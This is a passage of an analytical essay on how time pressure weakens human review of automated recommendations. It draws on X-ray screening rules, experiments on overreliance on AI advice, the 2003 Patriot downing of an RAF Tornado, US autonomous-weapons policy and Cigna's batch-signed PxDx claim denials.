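An auditor can easily check a 20-minute limit because the system records when each screener logs in and out. In the field study, the control group's sessions averaged 20.8 minutes, which seems to be within the leeway allowed by the word "normally" in the rule. A rule that let screeners continue until their performance declined would be much harder to enforce, since the detection rate takes months to measure reliably.

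However, the evidence does not support 20 minutes specifically. The simulation showed no loss of sensitivity over an hour, and the field data suggest that the safe length depends on how fast the bags arrive. The limit also gives airports less freedom in assigning staff and makes screeners in remote rooms spend more time walking to and from the checkpoint.

A regulator could reply that the limit doesn't need to be exact, because a missed bomb could kill everyone on an aircraft, while changing tasks too early wastes a few minutes of work. People who want a longer limit should therefore have to show that longer sessions are safe, and the existing trials don't quite do so. The simulation had no real threats or consequences. The field study covered one airport, had a margin of error of more than four points, and let tired screeners leave.

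This is a good reason to keep the 20-minute limit until larger trials have tested a longer one, but it is a weaker defence of a rule based only on time. The same caution would favour shorter sessions, or fewer bags per minute, when the load is high, and the rule requires neither. Buser and colleagues expect that preventing high load would improve overall detection only slightly at the airport they studied, because high load affected 15% of the images. An airport that is busy for most of the day would have more to gain.

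## Decisions made with AI advice under time pressure

Unlike the X-ray screeners, people in experiments on AI advice get a recommendation to accept or reject, which makes their task closer to sign-off. Researchers give them a series of cases, some with wrong recommendations, and vary how much time they have. Because the researchers know the right answers, they can measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. A reviewer with an overreliance of 40% would approve four in ten harmful proposals.

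In the experiments with published error rates, the advice was wrong or flawed in at least a quarter of cases. Harmful proposals are usually much rarer in real work. The airport studies suggest that people approve more readily when bad cases are rare, so overreliance could be higher in real work than in these experiments. Most participants were also online workers with only a small bonus at stake.

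### Treating aliens against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024) asked people recruited online to act as doctors for sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. For example, one rule prescribed tranquilizers for an alien with migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure, and the participant had to work out from another rule whether its blood pressure was low. Choosing the best of the five medicines earned a full point, and choosing one that worked but treated fewer symptoms earned half. All the information was on the screen, so participants didn't need medical knowledge.

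A simulated AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%, and gave a reason each time. Someone who always followed it would score 0.70. Swaroop and colleagues count accepting a second-best or wrong medicine as overreliance, so their overreliance figures include some fairly harmless mistakes.

One group had no advice. A second saw the advice together with each alien, and a third saw it only after answering and could then change the answer. A fourth got a random mixture of these three arrangements. To create time pressure, the researchers displayed one timer for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red when the time was up. People who saw the advice after answering had a further 20 seconds to reconsider. There was no penalty for running over the time for an alien, so that timer was more like a productivity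 target than a deadline.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute sessions, alternately with and without timers. In the second, 316 people each did one 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them. The table lists each result without timers first, then with them.

| Experiment and group | Average score | Seconds per case | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
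| 1: no advice | 0.58 → 0.59 | 63 → 41 | |
| 1: advice first | 0.74 → 0.72 | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| 1: advice second | 0.75 → 0.75 | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| 1: mixture | 0.70 → 0.65 | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| 2: no advice | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | |
| 2: advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| 2: advice second | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| 2: mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

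Swaroop and colleagues predicted that timers would increase overreliance when the advice came first. In the first experiment, overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.13), so the prediction was not supported. Alternating sessions with and without timers may have hidden an effect. People who began without timers and then had a session with them were much faster when the timers were removed again. The researchers think these participants had learned to hurry and kept hurrying, though practice could also have made them faster. If people do keep hurrying, a reviewer who has worked under a quota for months may not slow down as soon as she gets protected review time.

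The second experiment avoided this problem, and the prediction held. When participants saw the advice first, overreliance rose from 41% to 59% under time pressure (p = 0.008), while the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. A manager who tracked overall accuracy would have noticed little, because most of the recommendations were right and half of the others still earned half a point. The hurried participants had good reason to rely on the AI, since people without advice scored 0.51 under the timers.

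With the timers on, people who saw the advice second accepted less of the flawed advice than those who saw it first, but they took 14 seconds longer per case. Over 100 cases, they would accept about 18 flawed recommendations instead of 24 and spend an extra 23 minutes. Without timers, the two arrangements did not differ significantly.

Swaroop and colleagues conclude that time pressure changes which arrangement works best. Their evidence is weaker than it looks because they compared the arrangements separately with and without timers. Timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points when advice came first and by 8 when it came second. Based on the published standard errors, the 10-point gap between these increases has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so it could be due to chance.

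Earlier research had found that people rely more on advice if they get it only some of the time. Without timers, participants in the mixed group accepted more flawed advice on the cases where it came first than people who always saw it first. The researchers expected the second experiment to show the same difference under time pressure, but this prediction failed too, perhaps because the timers had already raised overreliance.

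None of the personality measures significantly predicted who would overrely. People's own behaviour was a better guide, since those who overrelied more in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten. They also answered faster. (The paper gives correlations of −0.04 and −0.02 for this, which are far too small for the reported p-values and may be a different statistic.)

In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group's hard cases under time pressure, the half of participants who overrelied most scored about 55% when the advice came before their own answer and 70% when it came after. The other half scored about the same either way and finished sooner when the advice came first. An organisation could therefore use seeded test items to identify reviewers who accept too much, and withhold the recommendation from them until they have answered. Nobody has shown that this works outside the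 alien puzzles.

### Time to answer and time to reconsider

When people answer before seeing the AI's advice, a deadline can shorten either the time for the first answer or the time for reconsidering it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the two separately in tasks that involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of objects. Participants followed the AI more often when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task. Participants tended to keep their first answers.

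A deadline may make people keep the answer they already have, which isn't always the system's, because changing an answer takes time. In most sign-off, the reviewer sees the proposed action before forming a view, so she starts from the system's answer. Psychologists call this pull of the first answer anchoring, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists it among the biases that weaken human oversight of agents.

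### Making people think before they see the advice

One way to weaken the anchor is to delay the advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had less. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of cases.

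People had no deadline in any of the designs. Two ordinary designs showed the advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these added a warning when the AI was unsure. In the forcing designs, people had to answer before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it.

The forcing designs reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, up from 8% but still below the 49% that participants without AI achieved on the same meals. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

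Across all meals, people chose the ingredient about as accurately with the forcing designs (57%) as with the ordinary ones (56%), so they must have lost on good advice most of what they gained on bad advice. Subtracting the cases where the AI was wrong from the totals suggests that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. On a rough estimate that counts rejecting a wrong recommendation as a catch and failing to follow a right one as a false alarm, the forcing designs made people somewhat better at telling good advice from bad (d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5) and also readier to reject advice of both kinds (c fell from about 0.5 to 0.2).

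On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 compared with 2.64). They also trusted them slightly less (3.72 compared with 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use them often (3.62 compared with 3.78), but the differences in trust and keenness were not significant. The conflict between comfort and safety was clearer in the correlations, where higher trust and preference were associated with worse performance when the advice was wrong. An organisation that picks its approval screen by asking reviewers which one they like may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through.

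The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct decisions rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding mental work and from 3% to 6% among the others, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the simpler question of which ingredient to remove.

A forced delay uses up time that a busy reviewer may need for checking. A 30-second wait on each of 50 requests a day takes 25 minutes, and she gains nothing from it if she spends it on e-mail. Asking for her own answer before she sees the AI's advice at least gives her a task related to the decision.

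Whether AI advice comes before or after a person's own judgment may affect decision time less for experts. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared X-ray readings in which the AI's findings appeared immediately with readings in which people first gave their own diagnosis. Swaroop and colleagues report that people spent no more time on one than the other. They also warn that experts who have already put effort into their own answer may pay less attention to the advice, even when it is right.

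### Pathologists and users of language models

The alien experiment, the most recent of these, was published in March 2024. Both it and the meal experiment used simulated advice. Newer studies have tested professionals and language models, and their results complicate the case for always delaying the advice.

In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024, final version published April 2025), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 trained pathology experts, who examine tissue for signs of disease. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. A timer ran for half of the images in each round.

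The researchers were looking for false confirmation, in which a wrong AI estimate resembles the expert's own earlier mistake and so reinforces it. They found signs of it and expected time pressure to make it worse. Instead, the timer increased reliance on the AI in general but made acceptance depend less on whether the AI's estimate matched the expert's earlier one. Experts in a hurry may have relied on the AI whether or not it agreed with them. This confirms the main result of Swaroop's second experiment among professionals. The weaker bias is not an improvement, because an expert with more time can at least treat a disagreement with the AI as a reason to look again.

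The result may not apply directly to sign-off, because someone making an estimate can move it part of the way towards the AI's figure, whereas a reviewer must approve or refuse.

Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, varied the time limit on a task and when participants could use a chatbot. The 393 participants read a set of documents, some of them unreliable or contradictory, and wrote an essay defending a decision on a civic question. They had either 10 or 30 minutes. The chatbot was available in the first third of that time, in the last third, throughout or not at all.

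With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who started alone. With 30 minutes, those who started alone did better, because the extra time substantially improved their work but did little for the group that had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, that group also remembered less of the documents than those who started alone. Participants' ratings of their own thinking hardly varied between the groups, so they probably would not have noticed the difference themselves.

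This suggests that extra minutes of protected review time may be wasted if the reviewer starts from the machine's answer, and that hiding the answer could backfire when she has too little time to work the case out alone. The alien experiments did not show such a reversal, since average scores were close whether the advice came first or second, with or without a timer. Writing an essay from conflicting documents takes much longer than solving an alien puzzle, which may explain the difference. Zhi and colleagues measured essay quality, not how often people accepted wrong advice, so their study is indirect evidence about whether reviewers would catch a harmful proposal.

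### Giving doubtful cases more time

An organisation that can't give every case more time can still choose which cases get more. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, first tested whether a few extra seconds help. They trained 47 online participants to predict from ten facts, such as absences and past failures, whether a student would pass a course. A statistical model gave a prediction for each of 36 students, but the researchers secretly reversed eight of its correct predictions. Each case lasted exactly 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds.

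More time helped participants catch mistakes they knew enough to recognise. They accepted 52% of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 33% when they had 25. They disagreed with about one in ten of the other 28 predictions however long they had, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree. But the model's published accuracy implies that about seven of these 28 predictions were also wrong, and one disagreement in ten means that participants caught at most 40% of those errors.

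Rastogi and colleagues then worked out how to divide a fixed amount of time. Their starting point is a formula for the accuracy of a person and an AI together:

A = p·a + (1 − p)(1 − w)

Here p is the share of recommendations that are right, a is the share of right ones the person accepts, and w is overreliance. Extra time should reduce w, but it may also reduce a if the person starts to doubt good advice. Extra time therefore helps most where p is low. The true value of p for a case is unknown, so the researchers used the model's own confidence as a stand-in. They proved that the best plan gives high-confidence cases the minimum time and low-confidence cases the rest. The proof assumes that more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. It is hard to believe that more time never helps on high-confidence cases if the system is sometimes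 confidently wrong.

Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes for 30 proposals, six of which are harmful. She catches a harmful proposal 40% of the time if she spends one minute on it, 60% with two minutes and 80% with four. (These rates are invented to illustrate that each extra minute helps less than the one before.) If she spends two minutes on every proposal, she can expect to catch 3.6 of the six. If she instead spends one minute on each of the 20 proposals that the system rates as low-risk and four minutes on each of the 10 it marks as doubtful, she still uses 60 minutes, but the number she can expect to catch depends on how many harmful proposals are in each group.

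| Harmful proposals among the 10 doubtful | Harmful proposals among the 20 low-risk | Expected catches, uneven plan | Expected catches, two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

If the system's doubt were unrelated to harm, the 10 doubtful proposals would contain about two of the six harmful ones, and the uneven plan would catch fewer than the even one. The two plans catch the same number when the doubtful proposals contain half of the harmful ones. In general, the uneven plan catches more only if the share of harmful proposals that the system marks as doubtful exceeds (c₂ − c₁)/(c₄ − c₁), where c₁, c₂ and c₄ are the catch rates after one, two and four minutes. The system's doubt must therefore predict harm clearly better than chance to make up for the review time taken from the other cases.

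A second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, with 479 participants and 40 predictions, tested their plan. One group had 25 seconds for each low-confidence prediction and 10 seconds for each high-confidence one, while another had 17.5 seconds for every prediction. The uneven plan did not improve overall accuracy, which was 61.0%, compared with 61.5% under the even one.

One likely reason is that the model's confidence was a weak signal of its accuracy. The model was right in 70% of the high-confidence cases and 60% of all cases, so it must have been right in about half of the low-confidence ones. The low-confidence half therefore contained 10 of its 16 errors, compared with the eight expected by chance. People also did not behave as the plan assumed. They accepted 84% of high-confidence predictions when they had only 10 seconds for each, compared with 88% in the group given equal time for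 every prediction. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that giving more time only to low-confidence predictions made the model look worse than it was.

A third group had the same uneven times but also saw whether the model's confidence was high or low. When the model was wrong and its confidence was low, this group answered correctly 43.8% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the group with uneven times and no label and 36.4% for the group with equal times. The extra seconds alone added about one percentage point, and most of the improvement came with the label. No group had the label with equal times, so the label might have helped as much without uneven times. Participants who had 25 seconds and no advice got 61.8% of the same cases right, so most of the harm from the wrong advice remained even in the best arrangement.

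Before adopting a plan that divides review time unevenly, an organisation can count how many of its system's past errors the system had marked as doubtful. That record becomes less reliable once the plan is running, because a reviewer who spends one minute on each low-risk proposal will overlook more errors there. Some of those errors will never be recorded, so the system's confidence will look more reliable than it is. To correct for this, the reviewer needs to give a random sample of low-risk proposals the full four minutes. Proposals that could do irreversible damage, such as deleting a production database, should get the longer check however confident the system is.

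## Patriot missile crews in 2003 and deadlines that cannot be extended

An air defence crew has to decide whether to fire before an incoming missile arrives, and nobody can extend that deadline the way an employer or experimenter can extend one they set for a sign-off. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot crew in Kuwait believed they faced such a deadline and shot down a British Tornado attack aircraft, killing its pilot and navigator.

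### What the crew saw and approved

Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots down hostile ones with missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, explains that Patriot's job in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

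The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force (RAF) inquiry. The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. and had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including no reply to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), an automatic radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer. The descending Tornado met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile.

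The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They got no reply to the identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge. They had about one minute to decide, and they launched an interceptor.

They had therefore relied on the computer's "missile" label when they approved firing in self-defence. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the label, but the computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for assigning it. A friendly aircraft with broken equipment would also have failed to reply.

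The crew had little independent evidence. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The RAF inquiry thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working. Nothing in the inquiry's summary suggests that anyone interrupted the crew, and keeping callers away would not have helped them, because they had too little contact with other units.

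### Causes besides the one-minute limit

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US investigators found the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, and that officials attributed the mistake to the Tornado's IFF. The RAF inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that there was no single cause. The last column of the table is an inference from the inquiry's findings.

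| Contributory factor | What the RAF inquiry found | Would more time have helped the crew? |
|---|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the known Iraqi threat | Yes, if the Tornado had stopped matching them |
| Rules of engagement | They did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft | Only if the crew doubted the classification |
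| Doctrine and training | Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system | Only if the crew doubted the classification |
| Communications | The battery had no direct link to headquarters | Yes, if a question and answer could get through |
| Battery's IFF | It lacked the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used | Probably not |
| Tornado's IFF | It had a fault that the aircrew did not know about | No |
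| Routes and airspace | Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries | No |
| Instructions to aircrew | They were misleading about flying without IFF | No |

Even with the Mode 1 codes, the crew might have received no reply. The inquiry thought the Tornado's IFF had most likely lost power, which could have stopped both the encrypted and unencrypted signals.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could therefore have learned something new just by continuing to watch, whereas a programmer who gets another two minutes can use them to open a file that already exists. The summary does not include how much of their minute the crew used, but they had been trained to engage early. Some of the pressure to hurry therefore came from doctrine, which the army could change.

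Patriot missiles shot down a second aircraft in the same war on 2 April, a US Navy F/A-18C, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The Defense Science Board identified three general shortfalls. The encrypted IFF signal performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems did not share and match their data well enough. Finally, Patriot ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack but not the conditions in Iraq, where coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days while Patriot crews engaged nine ballistic missiles.

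That is more than 4,500 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the software had recognised all nine missiles and mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, half of its warnings would have been false. A warning from even a very accurate classifier can be poor grounds for firing when real missiles are so rare.

These accidents alone are not enough to calculate how often Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications. That calculation also requires the number of times crews held fire after the software misclassified a friendly aircraft, which neither published report gives. The crews' main job was to stop ballistic missiles. They engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Making launches harder to approve puts some of that protection at risk.

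### Deciding in advance what may be engaged

When nobody can lengthen the final review, people can make some of the decisions earlier. Before aircraft take off, commanders can decide which kinds of target a crew may engage, where, and on what evidence. They can take hours or days over these decisions, consult other units and arrange protected review time. The crew then has less to decide in its one minute.

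The Defense Science Board recommended one such decision, setting aside safe return corridors. A crew would not normally fire at an aircraft in a corridor, even one that failed to answer IFF. The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for its return, but those procedures did not account for the batteries. The disadvantage of a corridor is that a hostile missile or aircraft inside it could get closer before anyone fired, and an enemy who discovered the route could use it deliberately.

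Setting stricter classification criteria is another decision that can be made in advance. The RAF inquiry called for much narrower criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. Simply requiring a closer match would reduce false alarms but also make the system miss more real missiles. Using intelligence about Iraq's weapons could do better, because it would remove false alarms triggered by flight profiles that no Iraqi missile had. But if Iraq had acquired a missile without anyone noticing, the system might not warn the crew about it.

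Stricter criteria for anti-radiation missiles would not have weakened the defense against the nine missiles that the crews engaged in 2003, because all nine were ballistic. The stricter criteria would not have saved White either, because the system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Deciding in advance can also spread a mistake. The broad criteria that led the system to misidentify the Tornado were set in advance, and they could endanger any friendly aircraft that flew a similar path near a battery using them. Unlike a crew's bad decision, which affects one launch, a bad criterion keeps causing false alarms until someone changes it. Commanders therefore need to test such criteria against friendly traffic and revise them when the war or the enemy changes.

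### Holding fire by default

A crew could also wait by default, and fire only if the track still looks hostile after a set time or is about to come too close to stop. Waiting gives a friendly aircraft time to turn or identify itself, but it leaves less time to intercept a real missile. On average, it saves lives if

(1 − p) · r · Lₐ > p · s · Lₘ

Here p is the probability that the track is a real missile, r is the chance that a friendly aircraft reveals itself during the wait, and s is how much the wait lowers the chance of stopping a real missile. Lₐ is the number of people who would die if the crew shot down a friendly aircraft, and Lₘ is the number who would die if a missile got through.

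Suppose an aircraft carries two people and a missile would kill eight. A 20-second wait reveals 60% of friendly aircraft and lowers the chance of stopping a missile by 10 percentage points. With these invented figures, the result depends heavily on p:

| Probability that the track is a missile | Aircrew saved by waiting, per track | People lost by waiting, per track |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.08 | 0.08 |
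| 50% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 60% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.12 | 0.72 |

Holding fire is the better default when the sky is full of friendly aircraft, but during a heavy missile attack it loses more lives than it saves, and each wait may also delay the response to the next missile. The better choice also depends on how many people a missile would kill, and the coalition feared that Iraqi ballistic missiles might carry chemical warheads. If a missile would kill 100 people instead of eight, waiting saves lives only when p is below about 11%.

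A crew can't estimate all this in a minute. Their commanders can choose the default beforehand, set separate defaults for ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and change them when the pattern of attack changes.

### A second source of information and realistic practice

A second source of information helps if it reaches the crew in time and does not depend on the same evidence as the first. A data link to headquarters could have met both conditions. But a crew that is allowed to fire only after outside confirmation can't defend itself if the enemy jams the link. A link that confuses two tracks could also label a missile as friendly, and the Defense Science Board found that US systems were far from matching tracks reliably.

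Some checks take no time from the minute the crew has to decide. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that a cockpit warning light up for every type of IFF failure. The RAF inquiry found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during its mission. A British missile unit regularly checked departing aircraft and had logged no fault with this one, but the absence of a logged fault is weaker evidence than a recorded reply. The check after take-off would take some of the controllers' time and might ground aircraft that commanders needed. It would also miss equipment that failed later in the flight.

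Training can prepare crews to question a classification quickly. The Patriot crew were fully trained, but they had practised recognising generic threats, not false alarms or threats specific to Iraq. A more realistic exercise would include friendly aircraft with broken IFF and batteries without a link to headquarters. Instructors would still have to include a higher proportion of missiles to friendly flights than in reality, much as airports add fictional weapons to X-ray images, because crews would otherwise hardly ever practise a launch.

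Practice with false alarms could also make a crew hesitate when a missile is real, so instructors need to count missed missiles as well as wrongful launches.

The Defense Science Board also recommended more operator control over Patriot, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado already controlled the decision to fire but lacked information that could have justified refusing. More control would therefore have helped them only with better displays or communications. Operator control also takes time, which is scarce when several missiles arrive together.

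### US policy on human judgment

The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers of weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its policy section sets no minimum time for that judgment.

It does require weapons to complete an engagement within a time and area that match the intentions of commanders and operators. If a weapon can't do so, it must stop or get further input from its operator. This limits where and for how long a weapon may act, so people must make some of the judgments before the engagement. The requirement doesn't guarantee anyone enough time to check a target.

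The policy is more permissive for some defences against fast attacks. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this review if they are meant to defend bases or crewed vehicles and vessels against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and they target objects, not people. According to Just Security, these weapons roughly match the idea of a human "on the loop", who oversees the weapon, rather than "in the loop". Supervision can thus replace sign-off where the deadline is shortest. The exemption depends on the weapon's intended targets, so it does not protect the crew of an aircraft that the software mistakes for a missile.

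Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for leaving the 2012 wording on human judgment ambiguous. But a fixed minimum review time would be a poor solution for missile defence, because a two-minute rule would have stopped the Patriot crew from firing at a real missile one minute away. It would be more useful to require the military to measure how long operators need to recognise a false classification, and to set a safe default for when they have less time.

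The policy may soon change, if it has not already. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates the latest revision to January 2023, but the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days, a deadline that passed by late September 2026. Senator Gallego (2026) asked in a letter about the directive how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that adversaries would manipulate systems to cause friendly fire.

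The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee endorsed writing "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. A bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" autonomous weapons that use AI. Neither phrase sets a minimum review time, and monitoring for long periods can itself cause people to miss errors.

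Military planners also cite the shortage of time as a reason for less human approval. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes an unpublished targeting doctrine from April 2026. The doctrine foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says the speed of future warfare may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

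Removing the crew's approval would not have saved the Tornado, because the software had already misclassified the aircraft and would have launched on that basis. Designers could program an automatic weapon to wait for a track to change, but they would have to decide beforehand how long it should wait and how much risk to accept for the people it defends.

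## Insurance denials approved in batches

Journalists reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, spent about a second on each claim denial prepared by software before signing off on it. Unlike the Patriot crew, the doctors faced no unavoidable deadline. Patients have since sued, citing the short review time as evidence, and California and Arizona have passed laws on how a doctor must review a denial.

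### How PxDx works

A bill to a US health insurer carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", compares the two. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted reasons for that procedure, the system pays the claim automatically. If not, it marks the claim for denial as not medically necessary and sends it to a medical director, a doctor the insurer employs to review claims. A proposed denial is harmful if it refuses payment the patient is owed.

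ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, using internal documents and interviews with former employees, reported in March 2023 that medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to submit 50 of them. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims.

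Muney also explained why Cigna wanted denials signed in batches. An ordinary medical denial went through a nurse and a medical director and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims than to examine them. Batch signing made it cheap to deny those claims. In 2014, for example, Cigna was paying for every test of the autonomic nervous system without review. Its officials estimated that adding the test to the PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. They added it even though they expected "a negative customer experience".

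People at Cigna weighed the costs and benefits of denying these claims at that stage. As with the Patriot's classification criteria, any mistake in the list would recur in every claim it affected. The doctor who signed the denials had the last chance to notice that a particular patient was an exception.

### The 1.2-second average

According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in this way during two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. ProPublica attributes the average to company documents but does not explain the calculation. The average may be the total time spent on batches divided by the number of claims. The former doctor's description of 50 claims in 10 seconds works out to 0.2 seconds each, so the two figures probably measure different things. Cigna says the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate.

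If the figure is right, doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 denials. At five minutes each, they would have spent 25,000 hours, equivalent to about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. Five minutes is only an illustration, and no law or medical standard discussed here sets it as the proper length of a review.

The number of denials per doctor puts an upper limit on review time without relying on the disputed average. An internal spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx cases for one medical director in January and February 2022, and more than 80,000 and 63,000 for two others. Former Cigna doctors said these numbers were denials. A doctor who worked 40 eight-hour days in those two months and did nothing else could have spent at most 9.5 seconds on each of 121,000 claims. Even without sleeping, she could have spent only 42 seconds on each. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions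 about the numbers, but if they are correct, the medical director with 121,000 cases can't have read the patients' files.

These reports contain no evidence that interruptions or a sudden rush caused the short reviews. Medical directors received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which may have encouraged speed. But Muney said reviewing each denial by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more medical directors. Cigna had saved money by leaving out time for individual review, so an uninterrupted hour would not have changed much for a doctor whose task was to sign a batch.

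### Cigna's account

Cigna (2023) responded with a press release and also published a longer list of facts about the process. The company describes PxDx as simple sorting software that matches codes, without algorithms or artificial intelligence, and says its purpose is to pay doctors faster. PxDx applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that are covered only for certain diagnoses, such as chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. For vitamin D tests, the software accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes.

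Cigna says 94% of the claims checked this way are paid automatically and the denied ones make up less than 1% of all its claims. If the 94% also applied in early 2022, 300,000 denials would mean at least five million claims were checked in two months. The company stresses that patients are not refused care, because the check happens after treatment. Doctors in its network should not bill the patient for a denied claim. The denial can be appealed, or the doctor can resubmit the claim with a corrected code, and the software will then pay it.

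Cigna says its process is largely based on that of Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, and that other insurers do something similar. It says its process is more generous than Medicare's because medical directors review the mismatches and will discuss them with the treating doctor. ProPublica, however, reports that Medicare's system rejects wrongly coded claims but does not refuse payment on medical grounds.

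Cigna also says that the savings go to the employers and other clients whose money pays for care, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims. Clarkson Law Firm's *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), filed for the patients, alleges that Cigna funded the plans of five of the six plaintiffs. If so, Cigna would have kept the savings on those plans. In its answer, Cigna (2025) did not admit the allegation. It admitted using PxDx to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

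Cigna described the doctor's role most fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. The company said that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approved the denial if they agreed. This contradicts Muney's account, and no court has yet decided which is true.

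Even by Cigna's account, the doctor mostly saw the information the software had already compared. She could catch a software fault, or a claim where the "other basic information" mattered. But if the bill carried the wrong diagnosis code, or a code that left out something important about the patient, she would see the same mismatch the software had found and reach the same conclusion. The missing IFF reply was weak evidence for the Patriot crew for the same reason.

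### The ruling of March 2025

The patients' lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, which made three claims, and Judge Dale Drozd granted part of that request in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

- The first was for the unpaid benefits, under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. Drozd dismissed it for all six plaintiffs because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment.
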